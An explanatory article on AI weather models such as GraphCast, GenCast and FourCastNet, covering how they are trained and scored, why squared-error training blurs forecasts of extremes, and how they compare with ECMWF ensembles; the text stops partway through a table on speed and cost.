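# AI weather models and the forecasting of typhoons, heavy rain, strong winds and drought

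## How weather forecasts are made and scored

For most of the past half century, meteorologists have relied on numerical models, computer programs that step the physical equations of the atmosphere forward in time on a supercomputer. Since about 2022 they have also had AI weather models, neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. AI models produce a forecast in minutes, with far less computing than a numerical model needs. FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were among the first. AI models now beat the best numerical models on most average scores, but researchers still disagree about whether they are also better at forecasting the most damaging weather, such as typhoons, torrential rain, violent winds and drought.

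The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organisation that has issued global forecasts since 1979. Its numerical models are the usual benchmark for other forecasts.

### From observations to a forecast

Every forecast starts with observations. ECMWF receives around 800 million of them a day and, after quality control, passes about 60 million to its forecasting system, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. Satellites detect radiation, from which the forecasting system has to infer temperature or humidity. Observations also contain errors and are dense over some regions and sparse over others, so they cannot by themselves provide the complete global picture that a model needs.

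The missing part comes from an earlier forecast. ECMWF takes a short-range forecast, which already contains information from previous observations, and adjusts it slightly until it closely matches the new ones, allowing for the likely errors in both. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Meteorologists call this blending data assimilation. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject, the method in use since 1997 repeatedly alters the starting point of the short forecast, within the limits set by physical laws, until the forecast fits observations spread over both space and time. An analysis is therefore partly a model product, and nearly all AI weather models start from one.

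From the analysis the numerical model moves forward on a grid. The points of ECMWF's current global grid lie about 9 km apart. ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate computing, puts this at 6,599,680 columns of air with 137 levels in each, or roughly 900 million points. At each one the model holds quantities such as wind, temperature and humidity, and the equations give the rate at which each quantity is changing. The simplest way to get from rates to a forecast is to multiply each rate by a short interval and add the result to the present value:

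X(t + Δt) = X(t) + F(X(t)) × Δt

Here X stands for all the numbers that describe the atmosphere at time t, F for the equations that give their rates of change, and Δt for the time step, which is minutes long in a global model. The computer repeats the step from each new state, many hundreds of times, until it reaches the last day of the forecast. Working models use refined versions of this method. One refinement is to calculate the rates again at the provisional end of the step and use the average of the two sets of rates.

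Some weather processes are too small for this kind of grid to represent. The rising air inside a thunderstorm may be only a kilometre or two across, and turbulence and cloud droplets are far smaller. Numerical models handle such processes by parametrisation, which uses approximate formulas, partly physical and partly statistical, to estimate their combined effect from the quantities on the grid. ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* gives the example of heat exchange between the ground and the air just above it, which the model turns into a change in the stability of the lowest layers.

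For extreme weather, the most important formula is probably the one for deep convection, the plumes of warm, moist air that produce thunderstorms and much of the world's heaviest rain. ECMWF notes that a grid spacing near 1 km would let a model calculate at least part of this convection directly, but its global forecasts do not yet run at that spacing. One of the main changes in ECMWF's forecasting system upgrade of 12 May 2026 was a revised treatment of convection and cloud, intended to reduce excessive rain that stays in one place and to carry showers from sea to land more realistically (ECMWF, 2026).

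### Why small errors grow

Around 1960, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz was running a simplified model of the atmosphere with twelve variables on an early computer. To examine part of a run more closely, he restarted it with numbers from an old printout, which had rounded them to three decimal places. According to his account, quoted in *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), the new run matched the old one at first, but the differences then doubled about every four days, and by some point in the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other. At that rate, an error grows about a thousandfold in forty days.

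Lorenz (1963) showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that, broadly, if the values in a system of equations stay within bounds and never settle into a repeating pattern, two states that differ imperceptibly can end up far apart. The weather does not repeat itself and nobody can measure it exactly, so a detailed forecast for the distant future may be impossible, however good the equations.

A deterministic model gives a single forecast, which does not show when this divergence will begin. Forecasting centres therefore also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. ECMWF has done so since 1992. Its present ensemble, which researchers call the IFS ensemble after the centre's Integrated Forecasting System, has 50 altered members and one unaltered "control", each forecasting 15 days ahead.

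Fifty members cannot explore every possible error in a model with billions of variables, so the alterations must be chosen carefully. According to *Part V* (2026) of its technical documentation, ECMWF adds random noise to the observations and repeats the analysis 50 times. Experiments showed that this alone does not represent the full uncertainty, so ECMWF also adds disturbances in the patterns that would grow fastest over the next 48 hours. Because the model itself is another source of error, ECMWF also randomly varies 27 uncertain elements of the parametrisation formulas during the run.

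Users can read the result as probabilities. If 35 of 50 members predict more than 100 mm of rain in a city, the forecast chance is 70%. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting defines an ensemble as reliable if events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. One storm cannot show whether a probability was right. Users can also average the members into an ensemble mean, which tends to score well but smooths out the sharp features of individual forecasts. Some AI weather models produce similarly smoothed forecasts.

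AI developers most often compare their models with HRES (short for high resolution), a single forecast from ECMWF. For years ECMWF ran HRES on a 9 km grid and the ensemble members on an 18 km grid. In June 2023 the ensemble also moved to 9 km, which made HRES and the control forecast duplicates. ECMWF retired the name HRES in May 2026 and now calls it the "ensemble control forecast". Its *Forecaster User Guide* treats the two as fully equivalent, and research papers still use the old name. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* warns users against treating the control as the definitive forecast. Over many forecasts the control is more accurate than any one altered member, but on a given day another member may be closer.

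### ERA5, the record of past weather

ECMWF upgrades its model about once a year, so its archived analyses come from many model versions with different biases. A reanalysis removes that inconsistency by running one fixed system over decades of past observations. ECMWF's current reanalysis, ERA5, gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940 on a grid of about 31 km. Most existing AI weather models were trained on ERA5, according to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), and many studies also treat it as the truth when scoring forecasts.

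ERA5 is less accurate for extremes than for ordinary weather. When Storm Egon crossed the English Channel in January 2017, the highest observed gust was 40.6 metres per second. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that the strongest gust in ERA5 was 32.7, about a fifth too low. An early run of its successor, ERA6, which has a 14 km grid, reached 38.7. This is only one storm, and ECMWF chose it to promote ERA6, but a coarser grid like ERA5's would be expected to flatten peaks. The first ERA6 data should appear towards the end of 2027.

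### How meteorologists score a forecast

Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they are made, so any comparison has to state the lead time, which is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. A three-day forecast for Friday noon starts at noon on Tuesday.

The most common score is the root mean square error, or RMSE. For n forecasts x and the matching outcomes y,

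RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

Suppose three temperature forecasts miss by 1, 1 and 4 degrees. The squares are 1, 1 and 16, their average is 6, and the RMSE is about 2.4 degrees, although the average miss is only 2. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, and the safest way to avoid them is to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Many AI weather models learn to do this because they are trained on squared error, whereas nobody tunes numerical models to a single score in the same way. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes comparisons by RMSE as arguably unfair to numerical models.

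An ensemble needs a score that takes in the whole range of its members. The standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, for which lower is better. In words, it is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the members themselves:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

E means "average of", y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two members drawn at random, possibly the same one twice. If three members forecast 30, 33 and 36 °C and the temperature reaches 36 °C, their distances from the outcome are 6, 3 and 0 degrees, which average 3. The nine possible pairs of members differ by 2.67 degrees on average, and half of that is 1.33. The CRPS is therefore 3 − 1.33 = 1.67 degrees.

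If all three members had forecast 33, the second term would be zero and the score would be 3, the error of a single forecast. The original ensemble scores better because its range included 36. Too wide a spread also worsens the score. Members at 24, 33 and 42 are 7 degrees from the outcome on average, and half their average separation is 4, so the score is again 3.

The same number comes out of a second formula:

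CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if that happened and 0 if not. The formula squares the gap between the two at every temperature z and adds up the results, so the CRPS covers every threshold, from the mildest to the most dangerous. In the first example, the forecast gave a probability of one third to a maximum below 33 and two thirds to one below 36. Neither happened, so the sum is 3 × (1/3)² + 3 × (2/3)² = 1.67.

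Raw errors also depend on how difficult the weather was to predict. Meteorologists therefore often report skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline, such as the usual weather for the time of year. A skill of zero means the forecast had the same error as the baseline.

### What counts as extreme

Some studies define an extreme by a fixed danger level, such as a wind of 64 knots (about 119 km/h). This suits engineers and emergency services, but a temperature that is routine in Kuwait may never occur in Iceland.

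Other studies define extremes by a local percentile. Biegert and colleagues used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2019 to find the value that only 1% of cases exceeded at each point on the globe. This gives every place its own extremes, though they may not be dangerous. Biegert and colleagues pooled all the months, so their heat extremes outside the tropics fall mostly in summer.

The strictest definition of an extreme is a value beyond the local record. Researchers can take that record from the whole archive or from the same calendar month only. Under the monthly rule, a mild January night in Siberia may count as an extreme.

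Events of this kind are so rare that they have little effect on an average score. The test by Biegert and colleagues covers most of 2020 and has about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome for each weather variable and lead time. These include 28,490 monthly heat records, about one pair in 700, and 7,320 wind records, about one in 2,800.

For example, a hypothetical model has a typical error of 2 degrees on ordinary days and 3 on record days, while a rival has errors of 1.9 and 6. With one record in 700 cases, the first model's RMSE is 2.00 and the rival's is 1.91. The rival scores better even though its error is twice as large on the record days, which matter most. Scoring only the record days would reward models that predict extremes too often, so statisticians have designed other scores to avoid this problem.

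### Tropical cyclones

Tropical cyclones are rotating storms that draw their energy from warm seas. Once the sustained wind reaches 64 knots, people call them typhoons in the western North Pacific, hurricanes in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and cyclones around the Indian Ocean.

Forecasters predict a storm's track, intensity and size, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. The track is the path of the storm's centre, and the US National Hurricane Center measures track error as the distance over the Earth's surface between the centre's forecast and actual positions. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report* that the center's official Atlantic forecasts in 2025 had average track errors of 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. At two days their skill was 72%, meaning that their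 errors were 72% smaller than those of a baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the typical behaviour of past storms.

A typhoon's intensity is its maximum sustained wind near the surface. The American centre averages the wind over one minute and Japan's weather agency over ten, so the Japanese figure for the same typhoon is usually lower. Forecasters measure size by estimating how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend from the storm's centre in each of four quadrants.

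The "actual" values come from the best track, the official record of a storm's position and strength every six hours, which an agency compiles after the storm has ended. The agency deliberately smooths out short-lived wobbles, so the best track may place a hurricane 5 to 10 miles from where its eye was at that hour. The National Hurricane Center scores a forecast only if the system was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it describes. These averages therefore don't penalize a model for predicting that a storm will continue after it has actually ended. Cangialosi and colleagues also caution that the best track is less certain for the extent of the winds than for position or strength, so errors in forecast size are harder to measure.

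## How AI weather models work

The neural network in an AI weather model is a long sequence of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's forecasts with past weather and corrects the parameters. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and making a forecast only requires running the calculations. Like numerical models, AI models step forward in time, but their steps usually cover six hours instead of minutes.

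### One forecast, step by step

GraphCast, for example, which Google DeepMind published in December 2022, represents the weather on a grid with a point every 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude, or about 28 km at the equator. The grid has 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points, and 227 numbers describe the weather at each one (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). Five of them apply to the surface: temperature, pressure, rainfall, and the eastward and northward parts of the wind. The others are six quantities, including temperature, humidity and wind, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. One global state therefore contains about 236 million numbers.

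Suppose a forecast starts at noon. GraphCast takes in two states, the analysis for noon and the one for six in the morning. It also receives facts that nobody has to forecast, such as the time of year, the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere and the location of land and mountains. The network calculates how the weather will change between noon and six in the evening, and adds that change to the noon state. For the next step, the evening forecast takes the place of an analysis: noon and evening go in, and midnight comes out. With G for the network and a hat for a forecast state, the first three steps are:

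X̂(t+1) = G( X(t), X(t−1) )

X̂(t+2) = G( X̂(t+1), X(t) )

X̂(t+3) = G( X̂(t+2), X̂(t+1) )

From the third step on, the network uses only its own output as input. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single AI chip. ECMWF's HRES forecast took about an hour on 11,664 processor cores, though it used a finer grid.

The second input state helps because an analysis describes the atmosphere incompletely, and the recent past gives some information about what is missing. In early experiments, Lam and colleagues got better forecasts from two states than from one, but a third added too little to justify the extra memory. Several other models use only one state.

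### Training on past weather

Pre-training teaches the network to forecast a single step, using examples from ERA5. The network receives a state from the archive and forecasts the state six hours later. An algorithm measures the error against the ERA5 state for that time, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect it, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) used 54,020 examples from 1979 to 2015 and went through the whole set 80 times.

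A network that makes good single steps may still make poor ten-day forecasts. In pre-training it always starts from a real state, but in a forecast it soon has to continue from its own slightly wrong output, and the errors build up. Errors also build up in numerical models, but their physical equations limit what can happen. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *FuXi* that a purely data-driven model lacks these constraints and can drift into unrealistic weather.

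The usual remedy is rollout training. The network makes several forecast steps in a row, feeding each output into the next step, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error over the whole sequence. FourCastNet's developers used two steps. Lam and colleagues gradually increased the number from one to twelve, so GraphCast eventually trained on three-day forecasts.

Rollout training needs a lot of memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step until it has worked out the corrections. Training on more steps improves forecasts at long lead times but makes them worse at short ones.

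Many developers add a last training stage, called fine-tuning, to prepare the network for live forecasts. ERA5 is not available in real time, so a live forecast has to start from the analysis that a forecasting centre has just produced. That analysis comes from a newer version of the numerical model, often on a finer grid, and differs slightly from the pre-training data. Developers therefore train the network further on a smaller set of recent operational analyses. For the operational version of FengWu, a Chinese model, they used ECMWF analyses from 2017 to 2021, according to *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026).

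A fine-tuned network may still reproduce some features of ERA5, including its weak peak winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined two fine-tuned models on the tropical cyclones of 2025 and found that the strength of the forecast storms was still closer to ERA5 than to the operational analyses. They did not compare the same models on the same storms with and without fine-tuning, so the cause is uncertain.

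### The main deterministic designs

A wind of 50 metres per second carries air more than 1,000 km in six hours, so the network needs information from distant points to forecast the weather at one point. Comparing every point on the 0.25-degree grid with every other would mean about a trillion pairs, which is too many. The best-known early models differ mainly in how they avoid comparing every pair and how they limit the build-up of errors.

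**FourCastNet** (February 2022), from the chip company NVIDIA and several American research institutions, was the first AI model to forecast global weather at 0.25 degrees. It cuts the map into small square patches and applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the map as a sum of waves of different lengths. Each wave extends around the whole globe, so strengthening or weakening one affects every patch. After the network adjusts the waves, a reverse transform turns them back into a map. The amount of calculation grows only a little faster than the number of patches.

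FourCastNet uses a separate network to estimate rain from its main network's output. Rain is hard to learn alongside smoother quantities such as pressure because it is zero in most places most of the time and very large in a few. Pathak and colleagues trained the rain network on a logarithm of the rainfall, because a network trained on the raw amounts tends to predict zero.

**Pangu-Weather** (November 2022), from the Chinese company Huawei, is a transformer, a type of network also common in language models that calculates how much weight each piece of the input should give to the others. Earlier AI weather models had mostly treated the atmosphere as a stack of flat maps. In *Pangu-Weather*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argued that processes such as convection only make sense in three dimensions, so they divided the atmosphere into three-dimensional blocks. To save computing, the network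 compares blocks only within limited windows, which shift by half their width from one network layer to the next so that information can spread further. It also learns separate adjustments for each latitude band and height, because the grid points crowd together towards the poles and because wind and temperature depend strongly on latitude and height.

Bi and colleagues limited the build-up of errors by taking fewer steps. They trained four separate networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead, and combined them to reach any lead time in as few steps as possible. A seven-day forecast takes seven 24-hour steps, instead of 28 6-hour steps or 168 1-hour steps. A 23-hour forecast takes three 6-hour steps, one 3-hour step and two 1-hour steps. This approach made rollout training unnecessary. Its drawback, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues call temporal inconsistency, is that forecasts for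 neighbouring hours come from different sequences of steps. The 23-hour forecast takes six steps and the 24-hour forecast takes one, so the weather may not develop smoothly from one to the other.

**GraphCast** (December 2022) moves the information from the grid to a mesh that covers the globe evenly. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners. The developers divided each triangle into four and repeated this six times, which gave 40,962 points. They kept the connections from every stage, so the mesh has both short links between neighbours and links thousands of kilometres long. Each point collects information along its links and updates its numbers, a process called message passing. The long links allow information to cross the globe in a few rounds. After 16 rounds, a final layer converts the result back to the grid.

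**FengWu** (April 2023) came from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and partner institutions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *FengWu*, divided the weather into six groups: temperature, humidity, eastward wind, northward wind, the height of the pressure levels, and surface conditions. Each group has its own network to process the input and another to produce the forecast, and a transformer in between combines them. For every value FengWu predicts a mean μ and also a variance σ², which measures the likely error. For an outcome x, training then minimises, apart from a constant,

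(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

An error counts for less where the network predicts a large variance, but the second term penalizes predicting a large variance everywhere. The network thus learns how much weight to give each variable and place, which GraphCast's developers had partly set by hand.

FengWu's other innovation, the replay buffer, is a substitute for rollout training that doesn't require the computer to keep a long sequence of steps in fast memory. The developers store some of the network's own forecasts and use them later as training inputs, mixed with real states from ERA5. They also store the forecasts made from those inputs, so the buffer eventually contains states from many steps into a forecast, and the network learns to continue from them.

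**FuXi** (June 2023), from Fudan University in Shanghai, addresses the trade-off between short and long lead times. Chen, Zhong and colleagues trained one base model and fine-tuned it into three versions, for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15. Each later version starts from the last output of the one before. To give the second version realistic five-day forecasts to train on, the developers ran the first on six years of data and saved the results.

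| Model | First published | Values forecast per grid point | Input states | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | February 2022 | 20, plus rain from a second network | 1 | 6 hours |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | 69 | 1 | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours |
| GraphCast | December 2022 | 227 | 2 | 6 hours |
| FengWu | April 2023 | 189 | 1 | 6 hours |
| FuXi | June 2023 | 70 | 2 | 6 hours |

*FuXiWeather2* (2026) replaces the chain of models with a single model, because chained models tend to lose "forecast activity", meaning that the highs and lows in their forecasts become too weak. It also includes a network that produces the analysis from observations and an earlier forecast, whereas most AI models still rely on a numerical forecasting centre for the analysis.

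### Why a single forecast drifts towards the average

GraphCast and several other deterministic models learned by minimising squared error, and this affects how they forecast violent weather. Suppose that a storm may or may not hit a town tomorrow. The wind will be either 10 or 40 metres per second, with equal chance, and nothing in today's weather shows which. A forecast f then has an expected squared error of

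½ (f − 10)² + ½ (f − 40)²

If the wind speed is equally likely to be 10 or 40, a forecast of either value is exactly right half the time and misses by 30 the other half, so its expected squared error is 450. A forecast of 25 always misses by 15, so its expected squared error is 225, the lowest possible. A network trained to minimize squared error therefore learns to forecast 25, a wind speed that will not occur, and never forecasts the dangerous 40.

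The same holds for any range of outcomes Y:

E(Y − f)² = Var(Y) + (E(Y) − f)²

The first term is the spread of the outcomes, which no forecast can change. The second is zero only when f equals the average. If the wind will be either 10 or 40 metres per second, and the chance of 40 is p, the best forecast is 10 + 30p. This reaches typhoon strength, about 33 metres per second, only when p is above roughly 76%. A warning service that relied on this number alone would issue no typhoon warning when the chance of a 40 metres per second wind was 70%.

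Absolute error, which Chen, Zhong and colleagues used for FuXi, does not solve the problem. The forecast that minimises it is the median, the value the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. If the chance of 40 is 40%, the median is 10, and the forecast leaves out the storm.

Averaging blurs a forecast map. If a typhoon may pass on either side of an island, the average of the two possibilities is a wide, weak storm. The blur increases with lead time because the range of possible outcomes widens, and rollout training adds to it. Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast on more steps improved its scores at long lead times but also made its forecasts smoother. They note that the equations in HRES do not blur a forecast in this way. HRES would forecast either 10 or 40 for the town, which has a higher expected squared error than the average but gives a realistic storm when it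 is right.

Wind speed forecasts have a further error because models store wind as an eastward and a northward part, and users calculate the speed from the two. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass on either side of a town, bringing a wind of 20 metres per second from the west or from the east. The average eastward part is zero, so the calculated speed is also zero, although the town will certainly have a strong wind. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *GenCast* that GraphCast's wind speeds were far too low on average, and they attributed this to the same effect.

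The averaging argument matters less when the outcome is nearly certain, as it often is a day ahead for large weather systems, because the average is then close to what will happen. It also applies only to single forecasts, so an ensemble could in principle avoid the problem.

### Ensembles that do not average

The way to build an AI ensemble that takes the least computing is to run a deterministic model many times from slightly different starting states. FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and FuXi have all been run this way. Because the underlying network learned to average, every member is blurred. Price and colleagues tested the method with GraphCast and found that the members stayed too close together, making the ensemble overconfident. In FuXi's ensemble, the differences between members began to shrink after about nine days, whereas in ECMWF's they kept growing.

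**GenCast**, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, uses diffusion, the method behind many AI image generators. In training, the developers add random noise to real 12-hour changes in the weather, and the network learns to remove the noise, given the two preceding weather states. To make a forecast, the network starts with pure noise and refines it over many rounds into a plausible change in the weather. It adds this change to the current state, then repeats the process for the next 12 hours. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast. Starting from different noise gives a different forecast, so the developers can produce as many forecasts as they want.

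A diffusion model avoids forecasting the average because it settles on one outcome gradually. In the first round the input contains only noise, and the best guess is still the average of all possible outcomes. The network moves only part of the way towards that guess. After several rounds the partly formed forecast is, by chance, closer to one outcome than to the others, so the network averages over fewer possibilities. For the town in the example, about half the forecasts would end near 10 metres per second and half near 40, with hardly any at 25.

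Price and colleagues illustrated the difference with Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GenCast's individual forecasts were as sharp as ERA5 even 15 days ahead, but the average of its 50 members was blurred and looked much like GraphCast's single forecast. GenCast achieved this sharpness in its individual forecasts with single-step training alone, without rollout training.

Diffusion is slower because the network has to run many times for each step. One 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on a Google AI chip.

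A faster method is to train the network directly on the CRPS. The network receives random numbers along with the weather and produces several forecasts from the same start, and the algorithm scores them together. With two forecasts x₁ and x₂ and the outcome y, the score is

½ ( |x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| ) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

For the town in the example, a network that always answers 25 scores 15. A network that answers 10 or 40 at random scores 0 when both of its forecasts are right, 15 − 15 = 0 when one is right and the other wrong, and 30 when both are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average score is 7.5, half that of the first network, so training on this score pushes a network to produce the dangerous wind as often as it really occurs.

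This formula differs slightly from the CRPS used to judge a finished ensemble, which also counts each member's zero distance from itself. With only two members, including those zeros would halve the second term and train the network to make its forecasts too similar. Statisticians call the version without them the "fair" CRPS. A weakness of the fair version is that if one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the score is zero no matter how wrong the other is.

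To avoid this, ECMWF trained the ensemble version of its own AI model, the AIFS, on an "almost fair" score, which removes most of the distortion while still constraining every member. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes the method. The trained model can produce any number of members.

**Functional generative networks** (FGN) are Google DeepMind's version of the idea. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) addresses a limitation of the CRPS, which scores each place separately. If a storm will hit exactly one of two towns, with equal chance, a model could draw the wind for each town independently and still get the best possible score at both. But a quarter of its forecasts would show the storm hitting both towns, and another quarter would show it hitting neither.

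Alet and colleagues addressed this by limiting the noise. FGN draws just 32 random numbers for each step of each member and uses the same numbers everywhere on the globe. Because these numbers have to account for all the variation between members in a state of about 87 million values, the network cannot easily change the forecast for one town without changing its surroundings in a consistent way. The AIFS ensemble uses noise that varies from place to place, which according to Alet and colleagues adds fine-scale variation.

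Chalumeau and colleagues independently checked whether FGN's storms are physically consistent. In a tropical cyclone, strong winds go with low pressure at the centre. FGN's training score does not require this relationship, but the model reproduced it as seen in the operational analyses, once the researchers had allowed for errors in the strength of the wind and pressure.

FGN also represents uncertainty about the model itself. Networks trained from different random starting parameters end up slightly different, and their disagreement shows where the training data leave the forecast uncertain. Alet and colleagues trained four networks and drew an equal share of the ensemble members from each. They pre-trained the networks on ERA5, fine-tuned them on HRES starting states from 2016 onwards, and finished by training on rollouts of up to eight steps. The rollouts helped but were not essential.

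FGN runs its network only once per step, so a 15-day forecast takes just under a minute. That is about an eighth of the time GenCast takes, even though FGN's network is much larger and it takes twice as many steps. Google has released WeatherNext 2, which uses this design, with its trained parameters and specialised versions for cyclones. Google now recommends it for new projects and keeps GraphCast and GenCast available for research.

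**FourCastNet 3** uses waves like the original but is otherwise very different. Its calculations follow the curved surface of the Earth, whereas the first FourCastNet treated the map as a flat rectangle. Its developers also trained it on the CRPS, applying the score both to the values on the map and to the waves that make up the map. The second score penalises forecasts whose short waves, which carry the sharp detail, are too weak or too strong. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that the model keeps a realistic mix of large and small features for up to 60 days and runs 8 to 60 times faster than the leading ensembles its developers compared it with.

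## Accuracy and lead time on ordinary weather

Comparisons of global models usually start with the 500 hPa height, the altitude (roughly 5.5 km) at which air pressure has fallen to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. It varies smoothly across the globe and shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather beneath them. Many papers give it as geopotential, in m²/s², and dividing by 9.81 converts it to metres.

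### When a forecast stops being useful

Meteorologists measure how well the forecast pattern of highs and lows matches the real one with the anomaly correlation, or ACC. An anomaly is the difference between the height at some place and the usual height there. With f for the forecast anomalies and o for the actual ones,

ACC = Σ f·o / √( Σ f² × Σ o² )

The sums run over all grid points, weighted by the area each point represents. A value of 1 means the two patterns are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. By convention, a forecast is useful, or "skilful", until its ACC falls below 0.6.

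The relation between ACC and RMSE shows why the threshold lies there. If the forecast anomalies are as strong as the real ones, whose typical size is σ, the RMSE is σ√(2 − 2·ACC). At an ACC of 0.5 this equals σ, the same error as always forecasting the usual weather. At 0.6 it is 0.89σ, only 11% lower.

The ACC does not depend on how strong the forecast anomalies are, so a forecast that makes every high and low half as strong as it should be has the same ACC as one that gets the strength right. Weakening the anomalies can, however, lower the RMSE. At an ACC of 0.6, shrinking every anomaly to 60% of its strength lowers the RMSE from 0.89σ to 0.80σ, although the forecast contains no new information. Late in a forecast, a blurred model can therefore have an RMSE about 10% lower than a sharp one. Early on, when the ACC is still 0.95, shrinking lowers the RMSE by little more than 1%.

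### The first models, 2022 and 2023

FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast all had their main test on the weather of 2018, which their developers had left out of training.

Pathak and colleagues compared FourCastNet with an ECMWF forecast on an 18 km grid, not with HRES. The two were about equally accurate for three days, and FourCastNet was ahead on some variables, such as wind and rain, for the first two. After three days it fell behind. According to figures collected by Bi and colleagues, its typical error in the 500 hPa height five days ahead was about 49 metres, against 34 for the ECMWF forecast.

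Pangu-Weather lowered the five-day error to 30 metres nine months later. Bi and colleagues reported that it beat the ECMWF forecast on every variable they could compare, at all lead times from one hour to a week. For 500 hPa height and temperature about 1.5 km up, a Pangu-Weather forecast was as accurate as an ECMWF forecast made 10 to 15 hours later. For temperature and wind near the ground, the gain was about 18 hours. The comparison had gaps because they could not retrieve the ECMWF forecasts for December 2018 and read some surface scores off graphs in the FourCastNet paper. They compared Pangu-Weather with HRES only on tropical cyclone tracks.

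Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast against HRES itself and removed two sources of unfairness. The first was that ERA5's state for midnight uses observations made up to nine hours later, whereas the HRES analysis uses only those from the next three hours, so an AI model that starts from ERA5 at midnight has some information from the future. Lam and colleagues therefore started GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when both windows extend three hours ahead. The second was that HRES starts from a different analysis, so scoring it against ERA5 would give it an error at the start of the forecast. They therefore scored each model against its own kind of analysis.

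GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of 1,380 targets, where a target is one variable at one height and one lead time. Its error in the 500 hPa height was 7% to 14% smaller. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, which had little weight in GraphCast's training. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. Lam and colleagues left rain out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall has known biases.

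They also tested whether blur explained the result by smoothing each model's forecasts by the amount that minimised its RMSE. GraphCast still won on 88.0% of the targets, so most of its wins did not depend on blur, though this count does not show how much the margins shrank.

AI models also extended the useful range of 500 hPa height forecasts. Chen, Zhong and colleagues put it at 9.25 days for HRES and 10.5 days for FuXi. Chen, Han and colleagues reported 10.75 days for FengWu, about a day and a half longer than HRES. A version of FengWu with a 9 km grid reached 11 days, according to *Improving Global Weather and Ocean Wave Forecast with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). However, HRES is easy to beat at this range because it is a single sharp forecast. The mean of ECMWF's ensemble is smooth, like FuXi's forecasts, and was slightly more accurate than FuXi after nine days.

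### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons have since shifted mainly to ensembles, scored by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Collins and colleagues reported in 2025 that FourCastNet 3 was more accurate than the leading numerical ensembles and about as accurate as the best diffusion models, the family that includes GenCast.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison, and tests Google's successor to WeatherNext 2 on the whole of 2024. The new model produces 64 forecasts at a time, gives surface weather on a 0.1-degree grid, which is about as fine as ECMWF's, and uses satellite images directly as well as analyses. Its CRPS for the upper air was about 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's, which corresponds to about six more hours of lead time at the same accuracy. Forecasts have historically gained about one day of lead time per decade,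 so a six-hour gain would once have taken two and a half years, but this one came little more than a year after WeatherNext 2.

Part of the improvement near the ground comes from the finer grid. When Rasp and colleagues compared the two models only at points half a degree apart, the newer one was still better, but by less. The newer model beat the IFS ensemble by more than it beat WeatherNext 2, and Rasp and colleagues call the gap between that ensemble and the AI models "generally quite large".

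Google also compared the models in real time, from 1 July to 11 August 2026. In the first week of the forecast, WeatherNext 3's CRPS for the upper air was about 10% lower than that of the AIFS ensemble, which ECMWF had upgraded in May. Measured against weather stations, the AIFS ensemble was level with WeatherNext 2 on temperature and slightly worse on wind. Measured against rain gauges, it did better than both WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble. Six weeks of one summer is a small sample, and Google was testing its own model, so small differences among the AI models mean little. The AI models' lead over the numerical ensemble is better established, because several groups have found it independently.

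### Speed and cost

An AI model is expensive to train once and then very cheap to run, whereas a numerical model costs about the same every time.

| Model | Training | One forecast |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 16 hours on 64 AI chips | a week in under 2 seconds |
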